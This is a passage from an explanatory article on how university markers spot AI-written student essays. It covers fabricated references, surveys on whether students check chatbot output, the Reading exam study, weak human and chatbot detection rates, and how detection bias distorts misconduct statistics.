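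Several students also thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database and makes something up only when it finds nothing there. If final-year computer engineering students believe this, students in other subjects probably do too.

Larger surveys give a rough idea of how often students check AI output. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) includes an April poll of 1,000 university students in Great Britain. According to Educate Magazine's *Only one in five say education prepares young people for AI future*, 43% said they usually or always check before using it. Among those who used AI for their studies, 89% had encountered problems, most commonly errors and made-up sources. Many students seem to know that chatbots can be wrong but still don't check regularly.

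In a survey by ProQuest (2026), which sells research databases to libraries, a higher share of students, about 60%, said they fact-check AI content always or most of the time. The two surveys may have asked different kinds of students, and ProQuest has a commercial interest in how students do research. Neither figure measures how many students look up references, because someone who rereads an answer to see if it makes sense might also say they had checked it. In the Michigan assignment, where checking was required, about half of the final reports still contained faulty references.

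Students also seem to be worrying less about errors. Stephenson and Armstrong found that the share of UK undergraduates who said false results made them less likely to use AI fell from 51% to 35% in a year. Chatbots may have improved, or students may have become less wary.

### What markers notice when both signs are missing

The best-known test of markers is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*) submitted 63 scripts written entirely by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, where real students submitted 1,134. The markers, who did not know about the test, flagged four of the 63 for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in two of the four flagged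 cases.

The study's design gave markers little chance of seeing either sign. The researchers asked GPT-4 to cite literature in the text without adding a reference list, and they deleted any list it added anyway, so a fabricated work could appear only as a surname and a year. The scripts also contained no AI disclaimers, although nobody had edited any out.

Markers who reported suspicions mentioned answers that seemed too good to be true, obscure literature that the course had not covered, and references that did not seem to exist. All four flagged scripts were sets of short answers. The markers flagged none of the 17 essays, but with so few essays, a true detection rate as high as about 16% would still be compatible with that result.

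Scarfe and colleagues think 6% probably overstates how often markers catch real cheating, since students would know better than to submit unedited output. But the figure may be too low for ordinary coursework. A bibliography gives markers more to check, and those who know a student's earlier work can compare it with the essay. Anonymous marking prevented that comparison at Reading. Some markers may also have had doubts they did not report. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, suggests that academics hesitate to flag work partly because they can't independently verify that a chatbot wrote it.

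#### When markers know to look

In later studies, markers judged whether a person or a machine had written each text. *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* reports that 28 educators judged four reflections each and got 2.7 right on average, compared with 2 expected from guessing. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal*, assessors correctly identified the source of 36 of 68 answers (53%). They recognised only 9 of the 20 that Microsoft Copilot had written.

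Even at the better of these accuracy rates, a marker's judgement is weak evidence. If a marker correctly classifies 67.5% of both human and machine essays (2.7 out of 4), the likelihood ratio is about 2. A judgement that a machine wrote an essay then raises the probability that one did from 20% to only 34%.

Blind marking also shows that AI-written essays don't always stand out in quality. At Reading, GPT-4's scripts scored about half a grade boundary higher than the students'. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that human markers gave physics essays at Durham University an average of 66.2 when humans wrote them and 66.4 when AI did.

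Suspicion that an essay is AI-written can still lower its marks. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers at a US master's programme rate up to 100 application essays each, about half of them AI-written. Given one of each kind, an officer would rate the AI-written essay as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality.

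Those figures measure agreement with GPTZero, the AI detector that the researchers used to decide which essays were AI-written. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT's release, so it probably raises few false alarms, but it may miss AI-written essays. The officers thought some essays were more likely to be AI than human, and GPTZero classed about a third of these as not AI-written. Some applicants may therefore have received lower ratings because officers wrongly suspected them of using a chatbot. Students can reply if a marker accuses them over a fabricated reference, but not if the marker lowers their mark without telling them about the suspicion.

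Teaching assistants quoted in *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* noticed work that seemed to have more than one author, with one part written like a postgraduate and another like the first-year student who submitted it. This is expected when a student pastes in a generated paragraph and writes the rest, but a friend's help or a closely paraphrased textbook can also produce it.

#### When markers ask a chatbot

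A marker who sees no visible sign of AI use may ask a chatbot whether AI wrote the essay. Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini this way on short computing texts in May and June 2025. The chatbots recognised 92–100% of ordinary AI-written text. When the researchers told the models to write text that would be hard to identify as AI-generated, the results depended on which model had written it, and the three chatbots recognised 0–16% of one model's text.

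The chatbots also mistook human writing for AI text. GPT-4 mislabelled 22 of 25 passages written before 2020 (88%), Gemini 8 (32%) and Claude 7 (28%). The paper's abstract gives the error rate as "up to 32%", which leaves out GPT-4's result. A chatbot that calls almost everything AI-generated will score well on AI text, so GPT-4's success there is little evidence that it can tell the two apart. The passages came from textbooks, research papers and teaching materials, not from student essays, but a tool with these error rates is no use in a misconduct case.

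### Which students markers catch

Fabricated references and leftover disclaimers mostly expose students who submit a chatbot's output without checking it, either because they don't know that chatbots invent sources or because they know but skip the check, perhaps the night before a deadline. Practised users are more likely to check, and those who edit the text will usually remove a disclaimer even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

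Inexperience with chatbots is common. In the UK survey, a third of undergraduates disagreed that they had used generative AI at school, and men were 12 percentage points more likely than women to say they had. If inexperienced students leave more signs, they will face a disproportionate share of misconduct cases, including at universities that don't teach students how chatbots produce references. This is a prediction, because no study has compared the students markers catch with those they miss.

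The effect on misconduct statistics can be large. As a hypothetical example, suppose every AI-written essay breaks the rules, and markers catch half of those by careless or inexperienced students and 2% of those by practised users.

| | Careless or inexperienced students | Practised users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in the first year | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| Essays in the second year | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
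| Caught | 50 | 28 | 78 |

In the first year, careless and inexperienced students write a fifth of the essays but account for 86% of the cases. In the second year, cases fall by a third while AI-written essays increase by half. A university that looked only at its cases would conclude the problem was shrinking and might credit its new policy.

Comparisons between departments have a similar flaw. A history department that requires long bibliographies and checks them will find more cases than a department that assigns reflective essays without references, even if students in both use chatbots equally often.

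The same bias affects what markers believe. They notice the AI-written essays that students handed in carelessly, which may well be worse than the rest, and seldom learn which ones they missed. The Reading markers found out only because the researchers told them afterwards. Markers who judge by the cases that come to light could easily conclude that machine-written essays are poor and easy to spot.

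Asking students directly introduces a different bias. In a survey Luckhurst reports in *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, most students denied using AI when it was forbidden, but several readers commenting on the article doubted their answers. By contrast, GPTZero classed at least one essay from 56% of the 2025 applicants in Isley and colleagues' study as AI-written, although the programme made them sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. These findings come from different groups, so they are not directly comparable. Self-reports and counts of visible signs probably both understate the use of AI against the rules, because people can lie in a survey or edit the signs out of an essay.

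Students who never use AI may also edit their work to avoid suspicion. One respondent to the UK survey described avoiding certain words for fear that an essay would "flag up as AI".

Both signs also become rarer without any editing, as chatbots search the web for real sources and seem to include fewer disclaimers. A fall in misconduct cases since 2023 could therefore reflect a change in the software rather than in what students do. Disclaimers were not a reliable sign even in 2023. The Reading scripts, 184 short answers and 17 essays that GPT-4 wrote and nobody edited, contained none. Even without editing, a chatbot with search can cite a real book for a claim the book does not make.
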